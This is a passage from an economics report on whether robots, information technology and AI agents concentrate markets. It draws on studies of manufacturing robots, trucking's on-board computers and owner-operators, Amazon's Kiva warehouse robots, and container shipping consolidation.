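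The comparison accounts for each firm's initial size, industry and location, so the buyers' larger size at the start does not by itself explain their faster growth. The third explanation is harder to rule out. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that firms with better prospects may be more likely to buy robots. A firm with a popular new product might need robots to meet demand, and its competitors would lose business whether or not it bought the robots.

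The French data also suggest that robot buyers' extra growth over five years shaped the structure of industry much less than initial differences in size did. Acemoglu and colleagues broke down the fall in workers' share of manufacturing income. Because robot buyers were large from the start, the fall in labor shares within these firms contributed 2.81 percentage points, while their expansion contributed only 0.14.

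### When smaller competitors automate more

In a preliminary draft, *Automation and Market Dominance*, Bennett (2020) argues that smaller firms sometimes have a stronger incentive to invest in automation than a large firm does, so the large firm's lead may not keep growing.

He used records of goods that arrived at US ports between 1994 and 2014. An algorithm picked out automation equipment by words such as "machine", "robot" and "automatic" in the description, and excluded items such as sewing machines and toy robots. A second algorithm matched the shipments to the plants that received them. The resulting data cover much more equipment than the other studies do, including bottle fillers and automatic looms. Robots made up only 1.8% of the shipments.

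Bennett also defined markets more realistically, using estimates of how far each industry's products travel to draw local and regional boundaries. A cement plant, for example, competes with plants nearby, not with every cement plant in the country. His main analysis leaves out national markets and monopolies and covers about 747,000 establishments in 115 industries.

For each market he calculated the revenue gap between the two largest sellers:

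gap = (leader's revenue − second firm's revenue) / leader's revenue

If the leader sells $10 million and the second firm $6 million, the gap is 0.4. As the gap widened, the leader invested less in automation and the firms behind it invested more. Concentration also returned to normal faster in markets where a firm automated, with about 57% of an unusual rise in the HHI remaining a year later, compared with 67% in markets where no firm did.

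Two opposing effects could explain this. The first is the fixed-cost advantage, which Bennett calls cost spreading. The second, which he calls market stealing, is that a firm with 90% of a market can win only the remaining 10%, while a small competitor could win much more.

In his model, two firms choose how much to produce, and the price is a constant A minus their total output. Each firm's best output is

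q = (A + competitor's unit cost − 2 × own unit cost) / 3

and its profit before paying for machines is q². Suppose that A is 100, the leader's unit cost is 10 and the other firm's is 25. The leader makes 35 units and the other firm 20, which gives the leader 64% of the market. A machine that cuts unit cost by 3 would raise the leader's profit by 144 but the smaller firm's by only 84. However, the smaller firm may have an older process with more waste to remove. If the machine cut its cost by 6 instead, its profit would rise by 176, so it would be willing to pay more for the machine than the leader would. If it alone automated, the leader's share would fall to 58%.

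Market growth determines where a firm's extra sales come from. In a stagnant market, a firm can expand only by taking customers from its rivals, and a smaller firm's rivals have more customers to lose. In a growing market, many customers are new. If they divide among firms in proportion to existing market shares, the smaller firm gains no share by cutting its costs, which leaves only the effect of cost spreading, and that favors the leader.

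The data partly fit this account. In markets that were not growing, smaller firms' predicted spending on automation rose above the leader's as the gap widened. But investment rose much more steeply with firm size only where sales had grown more than fivefold since the previous year, which must be rare.

Bennett gives the example of three regional markets for custom cables. In 2012 the third-largest producer in one of them spent nearly $50,000 on an injection molding machine. The firm's sales rose over the next two years, and it closed part of the gap with the leader, while the other two markets became more concentrated.

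The statistical result is fragile, however. Past investment affects today's revenue gap, so Bennett used concentration in other markets in the same industry as an instrument for the gap. Ordinary regressions without the instrument suggested growing dominance instead. The instrument is also fairly weak by the usual tests, although he considers it strong enough. The draft is inconsistent about highly concentrated markets. Bennett writes in the summary that automation reduced the leader's share most in these markets, but one of his market-level estimates showed no clear effect there.

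In slides from the same year, *Persistent Dominance and Automation*, he concluded that leading firms had become more dominant in manufacturing markets, but that automation had not caused this and had probably worked against it. The later, published version of the study, *Automation Capital Investment and Market Dominance*, no longer supports such a general conclusion. It finds that automation leads to concentration where investment mainly takes demand from competitors. Where investment creates new demand, the study cannot rule out that automation reduces concentration, but it does not show that it does.

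This nearly reverses the draft, in which competition for existing customers helped smaller firms. Such competition narrows the gap between smaller and larger firms only if the smaller firms win the business. The draft's average result therefore should not count as an established finding that automation weakens market leaders. But both versions imply that the same equipment can have different effects in different markets, which national studies of whole industries would miss.

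### Information technology and retail

Software is a closer comparison for AI agents than robots are, and economists have studied its effects for longer. In *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration*, Brynjolfsson, Jin and Wang used US Census data on individual firms and found that greater use of information technology was associated with larger firms and more concentrated industries, in both sales and employment. They also used instrumental variables and compared changes over long periods, and concluded that the relationship was probably causal. It was stronger for sales than for employment, which matches the pattern for robots in US manufacturing.

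Südekum and colleagues report that James Bessen found in 2017 that industries became more concentrated when firms used proprietary systems, meaning software for their own use that competitors could not simply buy. David Autor and colleagues found in 2020 that concentration had risen more in industries with more patents and faster productivity growth. The same was true where patent citations had slowed, which may mean that new techniques were taking longer to spread. The 2020 results are correlations, and large, successful firms might have produced the patents.

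There is also direct evidence that being larger leads firms to use more technology. Südekum and colleagues cite a study by Lashkari and Bauer, which found that French firms that grew for reasons unrelated to technology went on to use information technology more intensively. Cheaper technology would then benefit large firms most, even if it had not made them large.

Autor and colleagues estimate that the four largest firms' share of sales in the average US retail industry rose from about 15% in 1982 to about 30% in 2012. Many things besides computers could have caused this increase over three decades.

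A national figure can also misrepresent local competition. If a chain opens a store in a town that had only one shop, national concentration rises but the town's shoppers have more choice. Bennett cites several studies suggesting that concentration may have fallen within US counties and postal areas while it rose nationally. The local figure matters more to shoppers, but the national one may matter more for the question of who controls the work, because a chain's headquarters can direct all of its stores.

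### Which firms are adopting AI

In the newest data, large firms again tend to adopt first. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, matched accounts for ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for organisations, with the finances of listed US companies. The median adopter had revenue of about $2.3 billion, compared with $210 million for the median non-adopter. Companies in the top 5% of their industry by revenue were 11.3 percentage points more likely than others to adopt it.

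However, larger adopters used the product less per employee, possibly because only some of their departments used it. Adoption was also more common at firms that had invested heavily in research, software and general organisation by 2021, before ChatGPT existed. This suggests that firms needed existing skills and systems to make good use of AI, though it could also mean that well-run companies are more likely both to make these investments and to adopt AI.

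Chatterji and colleagues do not claim that size causes adoption. They either work for OpenAI or did the research as its paid contractors. Some of the companies they count as non-adopters may use a competitor's product. The study leaves out private firms. It also covers mostly conversational use up to March 2026, so it provides little evidence about companies that run fleets of agents.

*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) examines how deeply the largest listed US companies have adopted AI. Outside the technology sector, companies with deep AI integration had about 20% more employees than those with minimal adoption, but companies in between had slightly fewer. In the technology sector, headcount rose with each level of adoption and was about 36% higher at the deepest.

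AI adopters also had higher stock market values relative to their assets. But this link was much weaker once the study accounted for lasting differences between companies, in effect comparing each company with itself over time. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* takes this as a sign that highly valued firms are more likely to adopt AI. If AI had been the main cause of their high values, the link would probably have held up better within each company.

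*The emerging AI 'revolution tranquille' in America* (2025) finds that larger firms are more willing to experiment with AI, but that use has been rising across most industries and firm sizes, including among small firms in finance and insurance.

None of these studies measures whether AI adopters took sales from their competitors. The Chinese study by Cai and colleagues, which counted new firms, doesn't measure this either. The AI evidence so far therefore supports the second explanation, that large firms automate, but is not enough to test the first.

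### Do the robot results apply to rented agents?

A firm usually has to buy a factory robot, install it and fit it into a production line before the robot saves any money, but it can rent a software agent and pay for what it uses. If large manufacturers owed their advantage to the fixed cost of robots, rented agents should give large firms a smaller advantage. The model by Firooz and colleagues is consistent with this, since medium-sized firms also adopt robots when they are very cheap, which can reduce the leaders' share.

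Some European evidence supports this. Südekum and colleagues ran the same comparison for computers, communications equipment, software and databases, and did not find that the most productive firms or those with the highest markups gained disproportionately. They suggest this is because the fixed costs had already fallen and most firms had the technology. They add that software may matter more in services, which their data leave out. Service firms are likely to be among the main users of agents.

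Companies that rent agents still have some fixed costs, because they have to connect the agents to their records, decide what the agents may do and check their work. A large insurer can spread these costs over many more claims than a small one can. The robot results are therefore more relevant to companies that build their own agents or adapt them heavily than to companies that use a standard agent, which any firm can start using in an afternoon. Bessen's finding about proprietary software also applies to companies that build or heavily adapt their agents.

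AI agents could also help leading firms in a way that robots did not. A manufacturer that wins new customers may have to wait for more machines and floor space before it can serve them, but a firm whose work is entirely digital can add agents almost at once. A small cost advantage might therefore turn into a large market share much faster than it did in the French or American data.

All of these studies also measure concentration among the firms that use a technology, not among those that supply it. That was reasonable for robots, because a factory that has bought a robot can usually keep running it whatever happens to the manufacturer. But a firm that rents AI agents depends on its supplier every day, so the suppliers' market shares matter as well.

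## Why did trucking stay fragmented through earlier waves of technology?

US trucking companies have adopted on-board computers, satellite tracking and online freight markets since the late 1980s, but most of those that haul full truckloads are still very small. On-board computers changed who owned the trucks, but they did not concentrate the full-truckload market among a few large carriers. Over roughly the same period, the market for combining small shipments from many customers became much more concentrated, mainly because carriers in that market need an expensive network of terminals.

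### Before and after 1980

Before the Motor Carrier Act of 1980, a trucking company could serve only certain pairs of places and carry only certain goods between them, according to *Mom and pops are taking significant share of trucking industry*, an article in the trade publication FreightWaves. A firm with the right to haul furniture from Chicago to Dallas might have had no right to haul machinery back.

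After deregulation, companies could haul what they wanted, where they wanted, at prices they set. Many of the older, unionized carriers went bankrupt, and the firms that replaced them were almost never unionized. FreightWaves attributes the bankruptcies partly to the old carriers' dependence on fixed prices and protection from competition.

### Truckload and less-than-truckload

In full-truckload shipping, one customer hires the whole trailer, and the driver takes it straight from pickup to destination. Anyone with a truck, a license, insurance and a load can compete.

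A less-than-truckload carrier collects a few pallets from each of many customers and brings them to a terminal, where workers sort them by destination. Other trucks take the combined loads to terminals in other cities for local delivery. A new firm therefore needs terminals at both ends of a route, and enough freight to fill the trucks that run between them. Large networks also offer customers many more routes, since ten terminals can connect 45 pairs of cities and twenty can connect 190.

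Less-than-truckload and full-truckload carriage developed very differently after 1980. The ten largest less-than-truckload carriers had 49% of their market in 1979 and 75% in 2012, according to McKinsey's *The US truckload industry seeks a road to the future* (2017). The six largest full-truckload carriers had only 20% of theirs in 2015, up six percentage points from 2002.

The U.S. Census Bureau's *1997 Economic Census* shows a similar contrast. It counted 23,111 long-distance truckload establishments, which averaged 18 employees and $2.2 million in revenue, and 6,210 less-than-truckload establishments, which averaged 42 employees and $4.0 million. An establishment is a single location, so a carrier with a hundred terminals counts a hundred times, and the difference between firms was larger than the difference between these averages.

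The 2023 bankruptcy of Yellow shows how hard it is for newcomers to enter the less-than-truckload business. Yellow had ranked third in Transport Topics' *2022 Top Less-Than-Truckload Carriers* (2022), with revenue of $4.6 billion. Any carrier could bid for its trucks at auction, but FleetOwner (2025) reported that much of its network went to Estes Express, already the fifth-largest carrier in the Transport Topics ranking.

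### The number and size of carriers

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) counts the companies it regulates by the number of vehicles they operate. The table uses figures from FMCSA's *2024 Pocket Guide to Large Truck and Bus Statistics* (2025).

| Vehicles | Carriers in 2019 | Carriers in 2023 | Share in 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 289,408 | 418,526 | 53.2% |
| 2 | 101,044 | 123,353 | 15.7% |
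| 3 to 10 | 149,225 | 168,507 | 21.4% |
| 11 to 100 | 51,211 | 56,715 | 7.2% |
| More than 100 | 4,572 | 5,062 | 0.6% |
| None or not reported | 7,082 | 15,026 | 1.9% |

These figures include about 10,000 passenger carriers and many companies that carry only their own goods, and they don't measure how much freight each group moves. In *Owner-Operators' Outsized Impact On US Trucking Rates*, Schabas and Goodall, consultants at Oliver Wyman, use the same agency's records to count tractors, the front units that pull semitrailers. They report that the five biggest fleets have 4% of the country's 2.1 million tractors, while carriers with fewer than five tractors have 23%.

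If the five largest fleets together own 4% of tractors, no other fleet can own more than 0.8%, so the HHI for tractor ownership cannot be much above 80. Some local markets are surely more concentrated.

Large carriers sometimes merge with or buy each other. Knight and Swift agreed to merge in 2017, and in early 2026 Werner, the eleventh-largest for-hire fleet, announced it was buying the fifty-fifth-largest, according to FleetOwner (2026). But these deals involve a small part of a very large industry.

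### Why large truckload carriers have little advantage

Big truckload carriers do not save much per mile. The American Transportation Research Institute's survey of carriers, *Analysis of the Operational Costs of Trucking* (2026), found that truck spending in 2025 differed by only 5.1 cents a mile across truckload fleet size groups, which ranged from five trucks to more than a thousand. Large fleets get better prices on new trucks, but small ones rely on cheap used trucks, so medium-sized fleets typically pay the most.

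Large fleets also pay less for insurance. Fleets of more than 1,000 trucks paid 3.1 cents a mile less than fleets of 26 to 100, down from a gap of 4.8 cents a year earlier. FleetOwner's *Trucking By the Numbers 2025* (2025) put the average cost of running a truck at $2.26 a mile. A saving of 1% or 2% helps in a business with thin margins, but it is much smaller than the advantage a terminal network gives a less-than-truckload carrier.

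Large carriers also compete with owner-operators, drivers who own their trucks and work as independent businesses. Schabas and Goodall estimate that many owner-operators who have paid off their trucks can run them for less than 80 cents a mile before paying themselves. In May 2025 the market rate was about $1.72 a mile after allowing for empty trips. An owner-operator can keep working on a low income for a while, whereas a large carrier still has to pay its drivers. McKinsey notes that some owner-operators even take jobs at or below cost when the alternative is to sit at home.

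Shippers can easily move to a cheaper carrier, so a large truckload carrier has little power to raise prices. High prices also attract new competitors. During the pandemic freight boom, the number of new carriers approved each year rose to about 70,000, 59% more than in 2019.

### On-board computers and driver ownership

The best evidence on how monitoring technology changed trucking comes from two studies by the economists George Baker and Thomas Hubbard. *Contractibility and Asset Ownership* (2004) examines why some drivers own their trucks and others drive a carrier's trucks.

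A driver who owns a truck has a reason to look after it. A company driver on a long trip might speed, take a long break and still arrive on time, leaving the carrier to pay for the wear on the truck. Before on-board computers, the carrier knew little about a trip beyond when the truck arrived.

But driver ownership also causes bargaining problems over return loads, known as backhauls. The carrier's dispatcher often arranges the backhaul only as the truck nears its destination, and by industry custom an owner-operator may refuse it. A company driver who quits far from base has to find another way home, but an owner-operator can drive off in the truck. Owner-operators therefore have more bargaining power, and dispatchers have less reason to line up an urgent, profitable load that the driver might turn down.

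Baker and Hubbard analyze this trade-off with the property-rights theory that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig later applied to AI. On-board computers affected only one side of it. The simple kind, a trip recorder, cost about $500 in 1992 and stored a truck's speed, acceleration and stops. A more advanced system cost $3,000 to $4,000 and also sent the truck's location to the dispatcher and carried short messages. Owner-operators could still refuse loads, but either device let a carrier check how its employees had driven, so it had less need for drivers who owned their trucks. Baker and Hubbard therefore expected driver ownership to fall where carriers installed computers, especially on long hauls, where drivers had more opportunity to speed and then rest.

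They tested this with the Census Bureau's Truck Inventory and Use Survey, which asked owners of a random sample of trucks how they used and equipped them. Their data cover 19,308 tractors in 1987, when almost none had on-board computers, and 35,204 in 1992. The table shows the share of tractors that their owners drove.

| Usual distance from base | 1987 | 1992 | Fall in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
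| Under 50 miles | 8.4% | 4.5% | 3.9 |
| 50 to 200 miles | 11.8% | 9.1% | 2.7 |
| Over 200 miles | 21.1% | 13.9% | 7.2 |
| All | 14.6% | 10.1% | 4.5 |

By 1992, about 35% of company drivers' trucks on hauls of 500 miles or more had computers, compared with 7% on hauls under 50 miles. Driver ownership fell by the most percentage points on the hauls where computers were most common, but it fell by the largest proportion on the shortest hauls, so computers cannot have been the only cause.

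To separate the effect of computers from other changes, Baker and Hubbard sorted the trucks into narrow groups, such as California trucks hauling food long distances in refrigerated trailers. They then compared changes in ownership between groups that adopted many computers and groups that adopted few. In their main estimate, a rise in computer use from zero to 20% of trucks went with an 8% fall in the driver-owned share overall and a 15% fall on long hauls. Computer use rose by about that much, so computers would explain about a quarter of the 30% drop in driver ownership.

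The groups that adopted computers might have been moving away from owner-operators anyway. Baker and Hubbard therefore used the type of cargo as an instrumental variable. Carriers of dangerous goods, for example, have reasons to install computers that are unrelated to who owns the truck, such as showing insurers how they operate. With this method, computers explain about half of the fall in the use of owner-operators.

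The evidence that the effect was larger on long hauls than on medium ones is weaker, because the difference was not statistically significant in every version of the analysis. The main estimates for short hauls were in the opposite direction, which Baker and Hubbard attribute to a bias from grouping dissimilar trucks together. A simpler model that included every group showed no clear overall effect. Baker and Hubbard had expected this because nearly half the groups had no owner-operators in either year and so could not lose any.

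Two further results support their explanation. The shift away from driver ownership was stronger for trailers for which return loads are usually available, where a driver's right to refuse a load matters most. On long hauls, trucks with trip recorders also had better fuel economy, by 0.29 miles per gallon for company drivers and 0.13 for owner-operators. Monitoring should change owner-operators' driving less because they already had a reason to drive carefully, though the difference between the two groups is only marginally significant.

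Baker and Hubbard conclude that better monitoring led to larger, more integrated firms. But a carrier that replaces twenty owner-operators with twenty employees may haul the same freight as before, so firms can grow in this way without the freight market becoming more concentrated.

### Shippers' own fleets and hired carriers

About half of US truck tractors belong to companies that mainly carry their own goods, such as a supermarket chain that supplies its own stores. In *Make Versus Buy in Trucking*, Baker and Hubbard (2003) studied how on-board computers affected a shipper's choice between using its own trucks and hiring a carrier. They used the same survey and added data from 1997.

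Shippers often keep their own fleets because they want drivers to do more than drive. A driver who delivers groceries may also unload and sort them. But the driver might spend too long unloading and then speed to make up the time. Trip recorders show how long a driver spent at each stop, which makes these jobs easier to supervise and a private fleet more attractive.

The advanced systems could do this and also showed dispatchers where each truck was and when it would be free. This information is most useful to a for-hire carrier, which serves many customers and profits directly from keeping its trucks full. In separate work, Hubbard found that by 1997 these systems had led adopters' trucks to drive 13% more miles with a load.

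The survey data fit both predictions. Where the share of trucks with trip recorders rose by an extra 20 percentage points, the share of trucks in shippers' own fleets rose by about 2 points more. Switching 20% of trucks from trip recorders to advanced systems was associated with a 3-point shift toward for-hire carriers. The monitoring effect appeared for food, mixed cargo, petroleum and chemicals, which drivers often help handle, but not for raw materials and bulky goods, which they rarely do.

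These changes are small in absolute terms but large for this industry. Baker and Hubbard report that deregulation changed the balance between private and for-hire trucking by no more than 2 points. They estimate that computers had little net effect from 1987 to 1992, because the two effects canceled out. From 1992 to 1997, as the advanced systems spread, computers accounted for about 1 point of a 2.9-point decline in private fleets' share. An instrumental-variable estimate was much larger, but it was imprecise and could not clearly separate the effect of monitoring from that of scheduling.

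Asked whether information technology had led to larger or smaller firms in trucking, Baker and Hubbard answer "Yes".

### Logging devices, load boards and brokers

Not all technology gives large carriers an advantage. McKinsey describes a carrier that spent just over $2.5 million to install monitoring equipment in about 8,000 vehicles, plus $1.5 million a year for data, and cut its annual fuel bill by nearly $60 million. McKinsey expected small carriers to struggle to match such savings. But the equipment cost just over $300 a truck, and most of the total equipment cost rises with the number of trucks. A carrier with ten trucks could buy similar devices, although it would have less data to analyze and fewer routes to improve.

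A federal mandate required most long-haul carriers to replace paper records of driving hours with electronic logging devices from December 2017. Small carriers had more to lose if their drivers had been working longer than the law allowed and hiding it in paper logs. There is little evidence on what happened to them. Schabas and Goodall write that the supply of trucks tightened somewhat in 2018 and 2019 as the devices came into use, but that new carriers kept entering. The number of one-truck carriers in FMCSA's data rose 54% from 2019 to 2022 and fell 6% in 2023. The mandate did not stop small firms from entering, but the pandemic boom makes it impossible to tell from these counts how many it drove out.

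Brokers and load boards have helped small carriers more directly. A broker arranges shipments for a fee without owning trucks, and a load board is an online market where carriers can find freight. To find return loads, someone has to know which companies ship what between which cities. A large carrier can spread the cost of learning this over its whole fleet, but a one-truck carrier cannot afford it. A broker spreads the cost over many small carriers, much as a vendor of rented automation does. However, Baker and Hubbard point out that brokers have less incentive than a large carrier to find the best match, because they do not own the trucks and so keep less of the gain.

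The number of registered property brokers rose from 20,892 in 2019 to 30,716 in 2022, then fell to 28,351 in 2023, according to FMCSA. The number of one-truck carriers followed roughly the same pattern. But the freight boom encouraged both, and Schabas and Goodall think the survival of owner-operators has kept brokers in business.

### What a driverless truck would change

Large fleets continually have to recruit and supervise drivers, a problem that an owner-operator with one truck doesn't have. Average driver turnover was 44.2% in 2025, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. At that rate, a carrier with 1,000 drivers would replace about 440 a year. This cost grows with the fleet, so a carrier with 10,000 trucks doesn't necessarily spend more per truck than one with 1,000.

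A driverless truck removes this difference. The carrier doesn't have to replace drivers or check whether they are speeding, and no driver can refuse a return load. Owner-operators also lose their main way of competing, which is to work for less when rates are low. McKinsey put labor at 42% of truckload carriers' spending in 2017 and thought automation might eventually cut that cost by as much as 90%.

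On-board computers are a reason not to expect too much from this change alone. They made company drivers much easier to supervise, yet the six largest truckload carriers had only about 14% of the market in 2002. Entry was still cheap, and shippers could switch carriers.

Whether trucking stays cheap to enter with driverless trucks depends on who does the driver's other work, such as refueling, cleaning sensors, changing flat tires and dealing with crashes. McKinsey expected the largest carriers to do this best because they operate over a wide area. If each carrier needs its own depots along its routes, full-truckload trucking will have the kind of fixed cost that helped to concentrate less-than-truckload trucking. But if driverless truck companies or independent garages sell this support to everyone by the mile, a firm with one truck could still enter.

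Shippers could still switch carriers easily. This would limit what any one carrier could charge, but it would do much less to limit the power of a developer whose driving system many carriers used.

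## What do warehouses, container shipping and ride-hailing platforms show?

Truckload carriers stayed small largely because anyone with a truck could compete with them. Size is a bigger advantage in warehouse robots, container shipping and ride-hailing, but no firm has taken over any of these markets entirely. Amazon bought the leading maker of warehouse robots and stopped supplying its own competitors, but within about four years they could buy from other suppliers. Four companies came to control more than half of the world's container shipping capacity roughly sixty years after the first container voyage. Ride-hailing has one dominant app in some countries and two strong ones in others.

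### Amazon and Kiva

Kiva Systems, a Massachusetts company, made low robots that drive under a shelving unit, lift it and carry it to a worker, who takes out the item a customer ordered. Workers no longer have to walk around the warehouse to collect goods. Kiva's customers included Gap, Staples, Office Depot and Walgreens, according to Chain Store Age's *Amazon to buy Kiva Systems for $775 million* (2012). In March 2012 Amazon announced it would buy Kiva for about $775 million in cash.

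Kiva said at first that it would keep selling to other retailers. Robohub's *Filling the void left by Kiva’s 2012 acquisition by Amazon* describes how Amazon instead took all of Kiva's production. Amazon renamed the company Amazon Robotics in April 2015, and encouraged firms that wanted the robots to have Amazon store and ship their goods from its own warehouses. A retailer that agreed would benefit from the robots, but a competitor would be running them.

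Quiet Logistics, which used Kiva robots to fill orders, learned in 2014 that it would lose them when its contract ended. Its chief executive, Bruce Welty, and his business partner could not find a replacement, so they founded their own robot maker, Locus Robotics, in 2015. Former Kiva employees founded another, 6 River Systems, which the e-commerce software company Shopify bought for $450 million in 2019. TechTarget's *How Amazon launched the warehouse robotics industry* lists several more that appeared after Amazon bought Kiva, including Fetch Robotics and Geekplus. By 2016 many of these start-ups were showing their robots at a large trade fair.

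Some of the new suppliers took a different approach from Kiva's. According to The Robot Report, Locus's robots work with a warehouse's existing software and carry goods to a conveyor or packing station after a worker has picked them. Amazon's power to withdraw Kiva's robots did not prevent engineers from finding another way to reduce workers' walking.

Amazon's own fleet had 30,000 robots in December 2015, according to Siegel's *How Locus Robotics invented its own robot* (2015). By October 2026 it had more than a million, according to *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). Amazon also has more than 1.5 million employees, according to *亚马逊“机器人员工”数量突破100万台，人类员工数量超150万人* (2026), from the news site ifeng (凤凰网).

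Most of Amazon's million robots only move things. The company has just a few thousand arms that can pick up goods or parcels, though it expects to more than double that number in 2026. One arm, Vulcan, reaches into the highest and lowest compartments of a shelving unit. In the first three months of 2025, it attempted 5,157 picks and completed 4,690, or 90.9%. The system could not plan a pick for about 19.4% of requests, which went to people instead. Amazon has owned Kiva for 14 years and invested heavily, but it still relies on people for much of the work that Kiva's robots did not do.

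Amazon's robots also provide a rare measure of how much a large operator learns from its own production. Amazon trained a model on records of real grasps for Robin, an arm that lifts parcels from a pile. The model raised the success rate from 92.28% to 93.73%, 虎嗅网 reports. That removes about a fifth of the failures, which is useful for a company that handles so many parcels but is hardly an insurmountable lead.

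It is hard to tell how much Kiva contributed to Amazon's growth as a retailer because Amazon, like many of the manufacturers that bought robots, was already very large before the purchase. But the purchase clearly put the development, ownership and use of a million robots under one company, even though other retailers can now choose among many robot makers.

### How a few shipping lines grew so large

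In April 1956 a refitted oil tanker carried 58 containers from Newark to Houston. Containers came into wide use only after another decade of struggle, according to gCaptain's *The Box*, a summary of Marc Levinson's history of the industry. A crane can move a standard steel box from a ship to a truck or train without anyone unpacking it. Standard boxes also made shipping lines' services much alike, so the lines competed mainly on cost, as the International Transport Forum's *The Impact of Alliances in Container Shipping* explains.

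Larger ships cost less to run per container. The industry measures capacity in twenty-foot equivalent units (TEU), each equal to one standard 20-foot container. A ship needs a crew of 20 to 30 whether it carries 6,000 TEU or 24,000, according to *Consolidation and Competition in Container Shipping*, a chapter from the UN trade and development agency (UNCTAD). With a crew of 24, the smaller ship has one sailor per 250 TEU and the larger ship one per 1,000. The largest ship in service grew from 9,380 TEU in 2006 to 23,992 in 2022.

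A line needs a great deal of capital to use such ships. It promises customers a regular sailing, usually every week. If the round trip takes ten weeks, a weekly service needs ten ships, and they have to sail whether or not they are full. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Ports and container shipping* points out that space left empty when a ship leaves earns nothing and cannot be stored for later. Few lines can afford to run regular services alone on every route. In 2022, only 131 of the 402 long-distance services were run by a single line, with no partner supplying ships or renting space.

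Shipping lines have also invested in terminals. The share of the terminal business held by operators that shipping lines dominate rose from 18% in 2001 to 38% in 2017, according to the International Transport Forum. Independent terminals can lose customers as a result. After the Danish line Maersk bought its competitor Hamburg Süd, services to Buenos Aires and Callao in Peru moved from independent terminals to ones in Maersk's group.

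The four largest lines' share of world container capacity rose quickly until about 2018 and has barely changed since. It was less than 20% in 1998 and almost 60% in 2018. Shipping Italy's *Il consolidamento tra carrier marittimi preoccupa l’Unctad* (2022), which reports UNCTAD's figures, gives 42% for 2012 and 58% for 2022. In UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025), the shares of the top four add up to between 56% and 58% for both 2024 and 2025.

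The order of the top four has changed, however. Maersk led in 2018 with 19.3%, a record at the time. By February 2026, the Geneva-based line MSC had 21.4% (Schuler, 2026, *MSC Extends Dominance as Container Fleet Surpasses 7.2 Million TEU*), and by June Maersk had fallen to 13.8% (CNSS, 2026). Maersk had grown partly by buying other lines, whereas MSC mostly buys ships. New ships accounted for 695,185 of the 831,400 TEU that MSC added in 2025 (The Loadstar, *MSC, Mærsk & CMA CGM*).

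Control over container ships is much more concentrated than ownership. In 2022 the five largest container lines controlled about two-thirds of capacity, but they chartered around half of their ships from other companies. The five largest shipowners owned only a third of capacity. Measuring concentration by ownership would make the industry look much more competitive than it is for customers shipping containers.

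### Alliances

Most large lines also belong to alliances, whose members share ships and schedules but sell space separately and set their own prices. Small and medium-sized lines formed the first alliances in the 1990s to match the networks of larger competitors. The largest lines began to join around 2012, and by 2018 three alliances included the eight largest lines and had about 80% of world capacity.

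Alliances make concentration in container shipping difficult to measure. The International Transport Forum reports that the industry's Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) rose from about 300 in 1998 to almost 1,400 in 2018. The 2018 figure seems too high, since the shares the Forum lists for the eight largest lines give an HHI of only about 1,000, and the remaining lines were too small to add much. But if each alliance counts as one firm, the HHI is about 2,300. Counting the lines separately leaves out their joint control of ships and schedules, while counting each alliance as one firm leaves out price competition among its members.

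Customers often cannot tell whose ship will carry their goods. In June 2017 a cyberattack forced Maersk to shut down many of its computer systems, and some of its terminals stopped operating. Around that time, 20 other lines had containers on Maersk's ships, so a customer who had avoided Maersk could still have had goods on board.

Alliances are not very stable, though. The International Transport Forum counts four generations of them between 1996 and 2018, as members merged or changed partners. The industry reorganized again in 2025, when MSC no longer needed a partner to serve routes worldwide and left its alliance with Maersk. The alliance members and MSC together had almost 83% of capacity in 2026, according to Container News' *Shipping alliances carriers and MSC control almost 83% of market*.

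### Was it the container, the law or too many ships?

The container alone cannot explain when shipping became concentrated, because the four largest shipping lines still had less than a fifth of the market 42 years after the first container voyage. *The cube that circled the entire globe*, a Times Higher Education review of Levinson's book, recounts that containers took over quickly once they caught on, but profits were scarce and several companies collapsed in the 1970s and 1980s.

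For much of this period, lines on the same route could legally agree on prices and capacity through cartels called conferences, which date from 1875. Maersk and Evergreen stayed outside the conferences and won business by charging less, according to FreightWaves' *What ‘The Box’ teaches us about revolutionary change*. A 1998 US law let individual lines sign confidential contracts with customers, so conferences could no longer hold their members to a common price. The European Union ended the conferences' exemption from competition law in 2008. Many countries also stopped reserving cargo for their national lines.

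UNCTAD concludes that these changes at first increased competition, which lowered prices and profits. They also made it easier for a shipping line to expand abroad or buy a competitor. Deregulation therefore helped customers in the short run but gave weaker lines a reason to merge.

Overcapacity added to the pressure. Lines ordered larger ships to cut their costs, but the older ships usually stayed in service, with the same line or a buyer. The excess space pushed prices down, and small lines could not match the low costs of the largest ships. Alliances increased the surplus because a line was more willing to order a giant ship when it could count on partners to help fill it.

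Neither UNCTAD nor the International Transport Forum estimates how much each cause contributed, but the dates give some indication. The top four lines gained about 16 percentage points between 2012 and 2018, their fastest rise on record. By then the container was more than fifty years old and the main legal changes had already been made. The very large ships, which lines had begun to order in 2011, and the surplus capacity they created were new.

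In bulk shipping, a company that wants to move grain or iron ore usually charters a whole ship for a single voyage, and UNCTAD describes a market of mostly independent carriers that compete for each contract. As in truckload carriage, a new firm can start with one vehicle and needs no network. This suggests that container lines gained their advantage from running scheduled networks and not simply from owning ships, although bulk and container shipping also differ in other ways.

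### What has limited the shipping lines

Seas at Risk's *Impact of Scale in Container Shipping* (2024) notes that the largest ships cannot enter many ports when fully loaded. They also need bigger cranes and deeper harbors. In 2022 UNCTAD thought ship sizes had probably reached their maximum and expected competition law to restrict further mergers.

Carriers can also move ships to routes where prices are high. When demand for shipping from Asia to North America surged during the pandemic, new carriers entered the route, and the combined share of CMA CGM and COSCO, two of the four largest lines, fell by about three percentage points between 2020 and 2022. IKEA, Walmart and Amazon chartered their own ships.

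This protection is much weaker in small markets. The average country had 18 lines to choose from in 2006 and 13 in 2022, and the number of countries with four or fewer rose from 49 to 56. Some countries gained lines, including Vietnam, which went from 40 to 55. The number of lines affects prices. One study cited by the International Transport Forum found that Latin American exporters with only two lines paid 21% more than those with eight.

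Another wave of consolidation is possible. Schuler (2026) reports in *A Growing, Aging Global Fleet Faces a New Era of Shipping Disruption* that the world's merchant fleet is again growing faster than demand, and that disruption to shipping routes is hiding some of the excess. Air Freight News says the German line Hapag-Lloyd is likely to buy its smaller competitor Zim in 2026, and gives economies of scale as the motive for such deals.

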